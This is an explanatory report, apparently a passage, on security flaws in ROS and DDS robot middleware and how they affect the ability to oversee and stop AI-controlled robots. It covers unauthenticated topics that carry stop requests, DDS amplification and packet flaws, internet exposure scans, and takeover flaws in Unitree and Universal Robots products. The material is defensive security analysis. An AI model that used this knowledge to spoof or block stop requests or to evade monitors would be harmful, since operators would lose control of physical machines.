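# Security weaknesses in open robot middleware and the oversight of AI-driven robots

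## How robot middleware carries commands, sensor data and stop requests

Robot middleware is the software that passes messages between the programs that make up a robot. A robot of any complexity usually runs many small programs: a driver for each sensor, a program that builds a map, another that plans a path, and another that turns the path into wheel speeds. Middleware lets these programs exchange data without developers having to write network code each time. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System, or ROS, which despite its name runs on top of an ordinary operating system, usually Linux. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, ROS 2, as the de facto standard for robot software. ROS is open source, so anyone may read the code, change it and build products on it.

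The channels that carry camera images and wheel speeds can also carry requests to stop. This is convenient for developers, but it means that a security flaw in the middleware may do more than leak data, because someone who can interfere with a robot's messages may also be able to interfere with attempts to stop it. Being able to stop a robot matters even more when a learned model chooses its actions, since nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do.

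### Nodes, topics and messages

A node is one program in a ROS system, such as a camera driver or a motion planner. Nodes communicate mostly through topics, which are named channels. A node publishes messages on a topic, and any node that needs the data subscribes to that topic. The ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page compares this arrangement to a bus in electrical engineering, because every subscriber to a topic receives whatever any publisher sends on it. A topic can have several publishers or none.

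The same page describes the system as anonymous, meaning that a subscriber generally processes a message without identifying which publisher sent it, though it can find out. ROS 1 worked the same way, and both were designed like this for flexibility. A team can replace one laser scanner with another brand, or a real scanner with a simulated one, without changing the programs that use the readings. Recording is just as easy because the recording tool is another subscriber.

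Each topic also has a type, which fixes the form of its messages. The software checks that a field meant for a whole number holds one, but it cannot automatically check what the number means. It doesn't distinguish a rotation rate in degrees from one in radians, and it accepts a speed command of the right type whether or not the speed is sensible.

Besides topics, ROS 2 has services and actions. A service replies to each request, which helps when the sender needs to know that a task arrived or finished. An action is a longer job, such as driving to a shelf, that reports progress and can be cancelled. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022), the main paper on the system's design, gives navigation and manipulation as typical uses of actions. A topic is simpler than either because the publisher sends a message without waiting for an answer.

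Developers can attach quality-of-service settings to a connection, for instance to have lost messages resent or to specify how often a message should arrive. Lee and colleagues point out that, of the reliability, durability and deadline settings, only reliability enforces a delivery behaviour. A deadline setting can signal that a message is late, but it can't make the message arrive on time.

### From a central registry to distributed discovery

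Two nodes must find each other before they can exchange anything. In ROS 1, they do this through a central registry called the Master. The ROS documentation gives the example of a camera node and an image viewer node. The camera node registers with the Master as a publisher of images, but it sends none until another node subscribes. When the viewer node registers as a subscriber, the Master notifies each node of the other, and the camera node then sends images directly to the viewer node.

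The robotics incubator Willow Garage popularised ROS 1 as a research platform, and security was not a priority. As a result, according to Macenski and colleagues, ROS 1 had trouble delivering data over lossy links such as Wi-Fi, a single point of failure in the Master, and no built-in security mechanisms. The community produced a security extension that worked, but it was hard to maintain and fell out of date.

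ROS 2 drops the Master. By default it uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an open messaging standard that several companies with similar products had agreed on through an industry body, the Object Management Group. *ROS on DDS* (Woodall, 2014) made the case for DDS before the ROS developers had decided. DDS already ran in battleships, dams, financial systems and spacecraft. It had a written specification that outsiders could review, which ROS had never had. Its discovery was distributed, so programs could connect without a central program that had to keep running. The paper also reported that DDS users themselves acknowledged that its flexibility made it complex to configure.

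ROS 2 nodes find each other and connect through a process called discovery. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Discovery* page, a node that starts up advertises its presence to every other node in the same domain, a numbered group that keeps separate systems apart. The others reply with information about themselves, and two nodes connect if one offers what the other wants and their quality-of-service settings are compatible. Nodes repeat the advertisement periodically so that latecomers can join, and they announce when they go offline. The documentation's *Improved Dynamic Discovery* page notes that, by default, a node looks for all nodes on all machines on the same local subnet.

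In ROS 1, programs find each other through the Master, which accepts any program that registers. ROS 2 replaced the Master with distributed discovery, in which programs find each other directly. This solved a reliability problem but did not by itself add any check on which programs may join. Macenski and colleagues name the security standard that comes with DDS as one reason for choosing DDS over the alternatives, but the standard helps protect a robot only if its developers switch it on.

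DDS is a standard with several competing implementations, and ROS 2 puts a thin translation layer between its own code and whichever one the developer picks. The default is Fast DDS, from the company eProsima. The ROS 2 documentation page *Different ROS 2 middleware vendors* also lists full support for Cyclone DDS, RTI's Connext and Zenoh, a newer protocol that is not DDS. A flaw in one vendor's DDS code may not exist in another's, so knowing that a robot runs ROS 2 is not enough to tell whether a security notice applies to it.

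### The versions in use

The developers of ROS 1 stopped supporting its last release, Noetic Ninjemys, on 31 May 2025 and archived the main ROS code repository the same day. In *Upcoming ROS 1 End of Life*, a post on the project's blog, Scott (2024) warned users that there would be no more security updates or bug fixes, but stressed that existing robots would go on working. The software company Canonical offers security fixes for Noetic through 2030, free for personal use and for a fee to businesses (Canonical, *ROS Noetic is EOL*).

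It is harder to say how much ROS 1 remains in service. ROS 2 accounted for 91.2% of ROS package downloads in October 2025, according to the *2025 ROS Metrics Report* from Open Robotics, the organisation behind the project. ROS 1's share shrank mostly because ROS 2 grew so fast. Downloads of ROS 1 packages fell only about 5%, from about 12.2 million in October 2024 to 11.6 million a year later. Downloads are a poor measure of how many robots are in use, because one automated build server can fetch the same package thousands of times and a robot that nobody updates fetches nothing. Open Robotics treats the figures as ballpark estimates. Still, they give no reason to think that ROS 1 has gone out of use.

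The current ROS 2 release is Lyrical Luth, released on 22 May 2026 and supported until May 2031, according to Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*. Older releases are still in use. The ROS 2 documentation's *Distributions* page lists support for Jazzy Jalisco until May 2029, Humble Hawksbill until May 2027 and Kilted Kaiju until December 2026. Humble deserves the most attention because it made up nearly half of all ROS downloads in the 2025 report and has about half a year of support left.

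### One motion command and one stop request

An imaginary warehouse robot can illustrate how the parts of a robot system work together. The robot has an arm mounted on a mobile base. An AI controller, meaning a learned model or the program built around it, chooses what the robot does. A lidar scans the surroundings, using a laser to measure distances. A safety monitor, which in this example is ordinary software, checks the robot's commands and can limit or stop its motion. A motor controller drives the wheels and arm joints. The operator has a tablet with a stop button.

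| Part | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Reflected laser light | Distance readings |
| AI controller | Distance readings and the task | A proposed motion |
| Safety monitor | Distance readings and the proposed motion | An allowed motion, perhaps slower, perhaps zero |
| Operator's tablet | The robot's status | A stop request |
| Motor controller | The allowed motion and any stop request | Drive signals to base and arm, and the robot's status |

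Suppose the robot has to fetch a box from the far end of an aisle. The lidar's node publishes a sweep of distances, which the AI controller and the safety monitor both receive. The AI controller chooses a motion, such as straight ahead at one metre per second, and publishes it as a proposal. The monitor checks the proposal against the distance to the nearest obstacle and publishes the speed it will allow. The motor controller's node receives the allowed speed, calculates how fast each wheel must turn, and sends the result to the motor electronics over a cable inside the robot. All the earlier messages travel through the middleware. The cycle repeats many times a second, so a lost command is quickly replaced and does little harm.

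A colleague steps into the aisle, and the operator presses the stop button on the tablet. On this robot, the button sends a software stop, which travels as an ordinary message. The tablet's node publishes the message, the motor controller's node receives it, and the wheels brake. A true emergency stop normally goes through dedicated safety hardware instead.

The stop button works only if the tablet's program is running and has already discovered the motor controller. If the two sides have incompatible quality-of-service settings, they never connect. They can also fail to connect after an update, since the ROS 2 documentation does not guarantee that nodes from different releases, or nodes using different vendors' DDS, can communicate. The wireless network must then deliver the message, and the motor controller's node must read it. A robot moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres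 for each tenth of a second of delay. The motor controller must then keep the robot stopped while motion commands continue to arrive. If it treated the stop as just the latest instruction, the next command would set the robot moving again.

If the arm's movement is a ROS action, the operator's software can also ask to cancel it. But that request goes to the node carrying out the movement, so it helps only if that node can respond.

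The parts may also be less separate than the table implies. ROS 2 lets developers load several nodes into one process, and Macenski and colleagues give saving resources and reducing delay as reasons to do so. If the safety monitor and the AI controller share a process, a crash in one also takes down the other, even though a diagram of the system would still show them as two boxes.

### Oversight, safety and security

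Oversight of this robot means that a person or a monitor can see what it is doing and can stop it. ROS makes observation easy because any node can subscribe to a topic and read its traffic without changes to the rest of the system. The tablet gets its status display this way, and the monitor gets its lidar readings. Both receive only what other nodes have published, while an operator standing in the aisle can also see the robot directly.

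Researchers often work with the wider notion of safety. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned controllers, defines such a robot as safe if it stays controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent, even under faults and attacks. Controllability is closest to the stopping half of oversight, and one measure the survey proposes for it is how quickly hardware safety interlocks respond. The survey divides a robot into layers, with sensors and motors at the bottom, then middleware, then the learned model and other decision software, and cloud services at the top. On the warehouse robot, the middleware sits between the AI controller and the motors. The safety monitor, which exists to keep the controller from misusing the motors, also reaches both through the middleware.

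Safety is protection from faults and accidents, such as a worn brake, a programming error or a person in the wrong place, while security is protection from deliberate interference. People easily confuse the two, and Feng and colleagues remark that a single Chinese word covers both. An accident and an attack may have the same physical result, since a stray reflection and a hostile laser can both make the lidar miss an obstacle, but guarding against them takes different engineering. A safety engineer can estimate how often a part fails at random and add a second part so that both seldom fail together. An attacker may disable both at once, at the worst moment, so a low rate of random failure gives little assurance against attack.

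Work on robot security often discusses two protections, authentication and access control. Authentication proves who sent a message or opened a connection, and access control limits what each authenticated node may send or receive. On the warehouse robot, authentication would let the motor controller verify that a speed command came from the safety monitor, and access control would forbid every other node to send one. Access control does little without authentication, because any program could impersonate the safety monitor. ROS 2 provides both protections, along with encryption, through the SROS 2 tools, but security is off by default, according to the *ROS 2 Security* page of the ROS 2 documentation.

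A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public label for one specific software flaw. It consists of a year and a serial number, and lets vendors and researchers be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical. The base score reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult it is to exploit, what privileges that takes, and how it affects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It contains no term for physical injury. A flaw that only crashes a node may get a moderate score, but how much the crash matters on a robot depends on the node. Losing the safety monitor is much more serious than losing a map display. A weakness that follows from a design decision, such as accepting messages from anyone, may have no CVE.

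The warehouse robot described here uses the same middleware for drive commands, the operator's status display, the monitor's view of the aisle, the monitor's commands to slow the wheels, and stop requests. Some real robots have a stop circuit that doesn't use ROS, or a motor controller that enforces its own speed limit regardless of the messages it receives. So when a flaw in ROS or DDS is published, the first thing to check on any given robot is which oversight functions depend on the same messages as ordinary control.

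## Messages accepted without proof of who sent them

ROS 1 has no built-in way to prove who sent a message, and ROS 2 has one that is off by default. Without this protection, any program that can reach the robot's network can join the system and publish messages. The warehouse robot's motor controller would accept a speed command from a stranger's laptop just as it accepts one from the safety monitor, if the message arrived on the right topic in the right form. The system would also accept a stranger's stop request or false report that the robot had already stopped.

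### Why the defaults are open

The designers of ROS 1 deliberately left out security because, according to *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018), they had no clear model of the threats the software would face and were not security experts. The Master accepts any program that registers, so protection was supposed to come from running ROS on a network that outsiders could not reach. For remote work, the Open Source Robotics Foundation, which maintained ROS, recommended a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that makes an authorised distant computer appear to be a local one. Every PR2, an early ROS research robot, shipped with such a connection already configured.

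Accepting messages without proof of who sent them was a reasonable choice for a laboratory. Researchers who rewrite their robot's programs every week gain little from issuing credentials to each one, and everyone on the network is probably a colleague. It becomes a poor choice when the same software moves into a warehouse with shared Wi-Fi, or when someone temporarily opens the laboratory's network to the outside and forgets to close it.

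ROS 2 inherited a similar preference from DDS. DDS discovery relies on multicast, which delivers one message to a whole group of machines. Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues note in *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol* that this lets a system run without initial configuration. Authentication removes that convenience because someone has to use the SROS 2 tools to give each node an identity and permissions before the robot first moves.

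Rosbridge is an add-on that lets web applications exchange messages with ROS nodes. By 2018 it offered encryption, limits on which topics a client could use, and an authorisation mechanism, but DeMarinis and colleagues found that all three were optional and disabled by default.

ROS 1 refuses a service request unless the two programs hold identical definitions of that request. This check exists to stop programs with incompatible versions from misreading each other's messages, though it can look like security. It can slow down an outsider who lacks the definition, but many definitions are standard or published, and having a copy does not prove who the sender is.

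### Reading, sending and disrupting

An uninvited participant may be able to read data, send commands or disrupt service, and a robot can be open to one of these without being open to the others. Reading means subscribing to the camera, map or status data, which threatens the privacy of people nearby but does not move the robot. Sending means publishing commands or false readings that other nodes act on. Disrupting means crashing a node or flooding the network so that genuine messages arrive late or never. Disruption matters as much for oversight as false commands do, because it can prevent a software stop command from reaching the robot.

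DeMarinis and colleagues showed on two robots that the ability to read a robot's data and the ability to send it commands can exist separately. The first was their own Baxter, a two-armed research robot, which they tested from outside their laboratory's network. They could not view its sensors because the router blocked the connections needed to bring data out, but they could still change the picture on the screen that serves as its face, publish joint angles for its arms, and alter settings that keep an arm from oscillating. They judged that this access might also have let them disable a safety mode, though they did not report trying it. An owner who checked this robot's exposure by trying to open its camera feed from outside the network would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

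The second robot was Herb2, a mobile robot with arms at the University of Washington, whose operators had agreed to the test. The researchers received camera images at about 1.5 per second, made the robot speak, and turned its neck. To turn the neck, they needed a service definition that the laboratory had never published and had to supply. The operators said afterwards that out-of-range values could have damaged the robot. The test proved that a real robot could be controlled remotely, but it did not establish how much harm a stranger could have done, because moving the neck is fairly harmless and the arm programs were not running when the researchers first found the robot.

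Neither test tried to disrupt anything. The best evidence on disruption comes from the later work on DDS.

### Thirteen flaws in DDS, and a dispute about them

In 2021, Maggi and colleagues at the security companies Trend Micro, TXOne Networks and Alias Robotics and the DDS developer ADLINK examined six DDS implementations. They mainly used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many malformed inputs and watching for crashes. They reported 13 new CVEs, which fall into three groups.

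| Kind of flaw | CVEs | Access needed | Possible effect | CVSS | Fix status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery replies that can flood another machine | 4 | Network | Loss of service | 7.5 | Partly mitigated |
| Errors in handling malformed network packets | 5 | Network | Crash or loss of service, in some cases running an attacker's code | 7.0 to 8.6 | Three patched, two not |
| Errors in handling malformed configuration files | 4 | A way to supply the file | Memory corruption on a developer's or integrator's system | 6.6 | Patched |

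The flooding flaws arise because senders do not have to prove who they are. During discovery, the standard requires a participant to reply to the apparent sender of a message, which is easy to fake over the usual transport. The replies can therefore go to a machine that sent no request. The team measured reflected traffic at 2 to 33 times the size of the traffic that triggered it. The worst amplification attacks on the wider internet exceed 10,000 times, but the network inside a robot has much less spare capacity. A complete fix would require changes to the standard, and according to the study, even DDS's optional security features leave this discovery data unprotected.

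The other nine are ordinary programming errors that would exist on a closed network too. Five of them involve packets, and an open network exposes these to more senders, since anyone can deliver a malformed packet without credentials to a node that accepts packets from every sender. The other four involve configuration files, so exploiting them takes a different kind of access, and they mostly threaten the people who build DDS systems.

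The published accounts contain some inconsistencies. The study's introduction reports that vendors had patched or mitigated the vulnerabilities, but its detailed list marks both packet-handling flaws in one product, GurumDDS, as unpatched. Alias Robotics' *Improving the security of Data Distribution Service (DDS) for ROS 2*, a summary by one of the participating companies, also lists 13 CVEs, but it includes a third GurumDDS flaw and omits the one in another product, CoreDX. It scores the flooding flaws at 8.6, while the joint study scores them at 7.5. These differences don't change the general finding, but anyone checking a particular product should consult its CVE record.

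Alias Robotics and Open Robotics disagreed more sharply about what the flaws meant for robots. Alias Robotics publicised them as vulnerabilities in ROS 2 with potentially "devastating consequences". Open Robotics replied, in an e-mail to the trade publication Robotics 24/7, that most or all of the issues had been addressed and that nobody had documented an attack using them. It also said that two of the 13 flaws were in Cyclone DDS and already patched; one was in Fast DDS; three were in OpenDDS, which ROS 2 did not support; three were in GurumDDS, which was not in wide use; and four were in RTI's proprietary Connext. Katherine Scott, Open Robotics' developer advocate, said that the flaws lay in individual vendors' products, not in the core ROS libraries or the DDS specification.

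Open Robotics was right about the breakdown, which matters because a robot normally runs only one vendor's DDS. The study labels all 13 flaws as affecting ROS 2 because ROS 2 uses DDS by default, but only one of them would have affected a robot running Fast DDS.

Scott's statement about the specification is harder to accept, because the study traces the flooding problem to behaviour that the standard requires. That is why the problem appeared in four separate products and why the vendors could only mitigate it. Víctor Mayoral Vilches, a co-founder of Alias Robotics and a member of the research team, replied that several flaws remained exploitable in the development version of ROS 2 and that some proposed fixes did not work. His company sells a product that protects robots against such attacks, and Open Robotics had its software's reputation to defend. Robotics 24/7's report of the exchange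 does not identify which flaws he meant, so readers can't tell from it how much remained unfixed.

### Systems that answered from the public internet

A flaw that needs network access is a bigger problem if anyone on the internet can reach the system. Two research teams measured how many systems were exposed in this way by contacting nearly every public address under IPv4, the older and still common internet addressing scheme.

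DeMarinis and colleagues scanned about 3.7 billion IP addresses for ROS 1 Masters three times between December 2017 and January 2018, spreading each scan over seven weekdays. In each scan, they found machines that accepted a connection, discarded those that weren't running a Master, and requested lists of topics, services and settings from the rest. They read no sensor data and sent no commands during the scans, because an unexpected command to an unknown robot could hurt someone.

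The scans found 144, 122 and 102 Masters, across 28 countries. More than 70% were at universities or research institutions. Only a minority seemed to be robots:

| Apparent type | First scan | Second scan | Third scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, with both sensors and actuators | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Sensors only | 24 | 28 | 18 |
| Simulation | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| Master with no other programs | 37 | 29 | 26 |
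| Other or unclassified | 27 | 20 | 25 |

The team inferred the types of robot mainly from topic names and did not confirm that any hardware was attached. The apparent robots included research arms, drones, a surgical research system and a tethered mechanical fly that a laboratory seemed to be using to study insects. A few systems listed a topic for an emergency stop or for a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence makes a robot stop. These topics may only report the state of a hardware button, but they suggest that some robots sent messages about stopping over the same open system as their other messages.

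Many of the exposures were temporary. The researchers could match 41 machines across all three scans and another 48 across two, while the rest appeared only once. Herb2 was reachable because the scan coincided with an important demonstration. Although the researchers worked on robot security, the scans also found two of their own robots, a drone and a Baxter, that they had not realized were exposed. The Baxter had been exposed for months because they had opened a path through their router for a project and never closed it.

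The 2018 figures are out of date, since nearly all of the machines ran versions of ROS 1 several releases older than Noetic, the last one. The count also missed robots that were switched off, robots behind a router that blocked incoming connections, and any Master that did not use the default settings.

Maggi and colleagues did the equivalent for DDS over one month during their 2021 study. They sent discovery probes across the IPv4 internet, leaving out networks that are off limits to scanning, and removed obvious decoys from the results. They received answers from 643 hosts in 34 countries, belonging to about 100 organisations. China (333 hosts) and Finland (118) made up 70% of the total. The replies from 202 hosts revealed private internal addresses, which can help an outsider map the network behind them. At least 68 hosts ran outdated DDS versions, and the true number may be higher because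 most replies gave no version. Tens of hosts kept sending traffic indefinitely after a single small probe.

The 2021 count of 643 covers DDS systems in general, not just robots. DDS also runs in telecommunications equipment, data centres, power plants and air traffic control, and the organisations that the team identified came from telecommunications, cloud computing, software and research. The team chose not to probe more deeply, partly because doing so might have triggered unwanted behaviour in machines connected to the physical world. The 2018 count is therefore a better guide to robot exposure. The larger 2021 figure doesn't show that robots had become more exposed, because the two teams looked for different software in different ways.

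Internet scans like those in the two studies also miss the more common situation, in which a robot is invisible from outside but open to every device on its local network, including a visitor's phone on the warehouse Wi-Fi.

### A missing check on a commercial robot dog

CVE-2026-27509, a recent example published in February 2026, affects the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The US National Vulnerability Database attributes the flaw to missing authentication and access control on one DDS topic. The affected firmware versions are 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on the EDU model.

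The attacker needs no password but must be on the same network as the robot or one next to it. The attacker can do far more than send a false movement command, because the robot accepts program code through this topic, stores it and ties it to a button on the physical controller. The code stays tied to the button after a restart. When someone presses the button, the code runs with full administrative rights, so the attacker controls the robot's computer and can read, send and disrupt messages.

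MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), lists severity scores of 8.5 under the current version of CVSS and 8.0 under the previous one, both of which count as high. The current version also has an optional field for effects on human safety, which does not change the score. That field is empty in this record, which concerns a walking robot.

It is unclear which update, if any, fixes the flaw in the Go2. NVD names no corrected version, and neither does *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE*, the advisory from VulnCheck, the company that assigned the identifier. MITRE lists all other versions as unaffected by default, but that label does not show whether Unitree repaired the flaw in them or the finders never tested them. A later copy of the record in another vulnerability database, GCVE (2026), was updated in May 2026 and still mentions no fix.

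There is little sign that anyone has used the flaw outside research. In February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted a public demonstration of it but no actual attacks. On 1 October 2026 GCVE listed a statistical model's estimate of about a 0.4% chance that the flaw would be exploited within 30 days. Such models learn from attacks that security companies detect, largely on conventional computer networks, so they could easily miss an attack on one robot over one building's Wi-Fi.

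### What a count of flaws can measure

It would help to know how typical the Go2 is. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. It had help from the security company VicOne, whose researchers also organise the group's conference events, according to its entry on the competition site CTFtime. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), from the news site Modern Robotics & A.I., reported the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

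Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79%) described weaknesses that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby, for instance by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight required touching the hardware. The group classed 255 of the records as specific to robots, and found that:

- 167 (65%) were open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user;
- 127 (50%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software;
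- 81 (32%) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement and not through demonstrated attacks.

These figures support the view that network access is usually enough and that an intruder often needs no credentials, but it is easy to read too much into them. The first of the three robot figures, 167, excludes flaws that require user action. Under the official scoring, the Go2 flaw requires it because somebody has to press the button, so the flaw would be excluded even though it gives complete control of the robot. A record without a confirmed fix may also describe a flaw that the manufacturer repaired without announcing it.

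The database covers far more than middleware. Other robot flaws reported in 2026 involved an administration page with no login on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, and overly broad cloud permissions on Shark robot vacuums. As Modern Robotics & A.I. describes them, neither is a problem with ROS or DDS. A count of records also doesn't show how many robots each flaw affects. Before the manufacturer fixed the Shark problem in July, a researcher saw the kind of reply associated with the vulnerable command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in a single cloud region. A flaw in a laboratory prototype would add the same amount to the count.

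The contents of a vulnerability database depend on what people look for and what they agree to call a flaw. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) argued that existing databases held too little information about robots and gave a biased picture of them, so they built an earlier specialised one. When they announced it to the ROS community, a participant in the forum thread *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* asked whether such statistics should include errors in test code that never ships to users. Including those errors would inflate the total, but the total is too low if it omits design decisions such as the ROS 1 Master's trust in every node.

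There is little direct evidence of how often attackers exploit these weaknesses. During their scans, DeMarinis and colleagues set up a decoy to see whether anyone else was searching for ROS robots. It recorded only their own visit, but they used just one decoy and called the result far from conclusive. Open Robotics knew of no attacks using the 2021 DDS flaws, and CISA noted none using the Go2 flaw. These findings are weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A robot that accepts anonymous messages may also keep no record of who sent them. If so, its owner could easily mistake an attack for a malfunction.

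## Command injection and takeover of the robot's main computer

Command injection is a flaw that makes a program run input as an instruction instead of treating it as data. It can give an attacker control of the computer that handles all of a robot's messages, whereas access to an open topic only lets someone send particular messages. Suppose the warehouse robot has a web page where staff name and save a map, and the program behind the page puts that name into an operating system command. If the program doesn't check the name, someone can enter text that the operating system will run as a further command.

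Code injection and unsafe deserialization are closely related to command injection. In code injection, a program runs its input as code in a language such as Python. In unsafe deserialization, a program converts received data back into the objects it works with, and in doing so runs code hidden in the data.

Publishing on the warehouse robot's speed topic only lets a stranger request speeds, and a limit inside the motor controller would still apply. An injection flaw gives more control because it lets the stranger run any program that the flawed program's account is allowed to run. If that account has full administrative rights, the stranger can change or stop all the software on the computer. The Go2 flaw described earlier let a stranger run programs by publishing on an unprotected topic, because that topic accepted program code.

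*MSA-16* (2024), an advisory from Mobile Industrial Robots on its MiR mobile robots and fleet management software, reports that any logged-in user could exploit a command injection flaw to control the underlying operating system. The login requirement would not stop an employee whose account had few privileges, or anyone who had stolen that employee's password. The company rated the flaw's severity at 8.8 and fixed it in version 3.0.0. The advisory does not name the middleware in these robots.

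Injection flaws are usually easier to repair than open topics, because the developer can correct one program and issue an update without setting up credentials for every node.

### Code injection in the ROS 1 tools

In July 2025, Canonical disclosed five code-injection flaws in the command-line tools of ROS 1, which engineers use to inspect and run robots. *Bug#1110773* (Bonaccorso, 2025) lists all five for the Linux distribution Debian. The affected tools set parameters, start nodes, print a topic's messages, measure how often messages arrive, and filter recordings. Each passed user input to a Python function that runs text as code. The flaws exist in every ROS 1 release up to Noetic.

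These flaws are real but offer a poor way into a robot. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-41921* (2025) and Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-39835* (2025) give two of them a score of 7.8, which counts as high. To exploit either, an attacker needs local access and a user who takes some action, such as running the tool on text the attacker supplied. An engineer who can already type commands on the robot gains nothing new. The danger is greater if a developer has built a service that passes outsiders' text to one of these tools. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-3753* (2025), which covers the flaw in the recording tool, CISA noted no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate an attack, but rated the technical impact as total.

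Whether an owner can get a fix depends on where the robot's copy of ROS came from. The ROS developers had ended support for Noetic about seven weeks before the flaws became public, and CIRCL's *CVE-2025-3753* (2025), another copy of the same record, lists moving to ROS 2 as the only remedy. Canonical, however, fixed the two flaws scored 7.8 in the packages it maintains for Noetic and two older releases under its extended support service. Ubuntu also distributes a separate package of the same ROS software, which its security team had not yet evaluated on several Ubuntu versions in late July 2025. Bonaccorso was unsure how Debian should handle the flaws and asked whether it should remove every ROS 1 package.

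A similar flaw became public a few months earlier, while Noetic still had support, so the fix went into Noetic itself and was available to every user. In April 2025, Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-39780* (2025) described the flaw as unsafe deserialization in a tool that changes the settings of running nodes.

Canonical charges businesses for security fixes to old ROS versions, so it has a commercial interest here. *Security vulnerability audits in ROS ESM* cites flaws that Canonical's engineers found with automated code analysis as evidence of the service's value. But the five records identify the tool and the faulty function, so anyone can check them against the open code.

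### Eighty-three disputed entries

A much larger set of ROS entries lacks that kind of detail. In April 2024, Mark Esler, who worked at Canonical, wrote in *83 bogus CVEs assigned to Robot Operating System (ROS)* (Esler, 2024) that 83 CVEs credited to the researchers Yash Patel and Parag Rughani offered no evidence that a flaw existed. One described ROS Kinetic, a ROS 1 release, running with a version of Python it does not support. Three cited a paper whose more technical part came from a ROS 2 beginners' tutorial. Some promised an update from the ROS 2 developers, but the core developers told Canonical that nobody had contacted them and that the flaws were probably not real.

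Patel (2024) replied about two hours later in *Re*, defending the findings and saying they came from laboratory attacks on actual robots. Patel said the descriptions were vague because the papers were still awaiting publication, promised a document with the evidence, and offered to request withdrawal of the entries if doubts remained.

By then Canonical had asked MITRE, which assigned the identifiers, to revoke the entries, and each description had gained a note that several third parties disputed it. One entry, NVD's *CVE-2023-51202*, alleges command injection in an older ROS 2 release but places it only in "command processing or system call components", which could mean almost any program. Freexian's *CVE-2024-29442*, on another of the entries, includes a note calling it a bogus report that lacks all details.

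These entries can still look alarming in a security scan. NVD's *CVE-2023-51208* (2024) lists a CVSS score of 9.8 from NIST, the US standards institute, which chose the most serious answer to nearly every scoring question. The score is based on what the description alleges, so it is not evidence that the flaw exists. The 83 entries name no program and provide no test that others can repeat, so they give no good reason to think that ROS 2 itself contains these flaws.

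### A flaw in proprietary robot arms

The best-documented takeover flaw in an industrial robot was in PolyScope 5, which is proprietary software rather than open middleware. It runs on collaborative arms, designed to work near people, from the Danish company Universal Robots. One of the software's network services passed input to the operating system without proper checks, so an attacker who could reach the service could run code on the arm's controller without logging in. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and reports a fix in version 5.25.1.

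The US database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), lists only versions before 5.21.1 as affected, so owners who rely on it may wrongly conclude that a robot on version 5.22 doesn't need the update. The manufacturer's own figure is the better guide.

A robot is exposed only if its owner has enabled the service and an attacker can reach it over the network. Universal Robots pointed out that company firewalls normally block direct access from the internet. It recommended that owners who could not update at once switch the service off or restrict it to trusted machines. CISA had received no reports of attacks using the flaw when the advisory was published in May 2026.

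Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, had less confidence in firewalls. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens said that the networks behind them often have no internal divisions, so gaining initial access may not be difficult. The arm's control box is a general-purpose Linux computer connected to other equipment. Mens considered complete control of one arm the least severe outcome and thought an attacker could compromise a whole fleet. The advisory confirms that an attacker could take over the controller, but it does not discuss whether the arm's safety functions would still work.

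### Takeovers of Unitree robots

Unitree's robots have had several flaws of this kind. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one that gave an intruder full control of several models through their Bluetooth setup.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), either could give an attacker full administrative control of the computer that controls the robot's movement. An attacker could exploit one from the robot's local network and the other from within Bluetooth range. Both flaws are in programs that Unitree adds to the robot, so replacing its middleware would not remove them.

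Unitree repaired a faulty check in its cloud service in July 2026, and Laflamme confirmed that this stopped the original Bluetooth demonstration from working. The repair did not correct the software on the robot. In late August, The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware version fixed either flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that the attack had worked on firmware up to version 1.5.2, but this does not confirm that a later version fixed the flaws.

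In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) described another flaw in the Go2, which uses DDS. It is a command injection flaw in versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with a severity score of 9.4 and no known exploitation. The Go2 flaw published in February mostly affected older versions, so updating to avoid it could have left a robot open to takeover through the newer flaw.

### The computer that runs the AI controller

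Some robots run their learned model on a second, more powerful computer. LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform from the AI company Hugging Face, supports this arrangement. The robot sends its observations to a server, the model on the server chooses actions, and the robot carries them out. The connection between the robot and the server uses neither ROS nor DDS.

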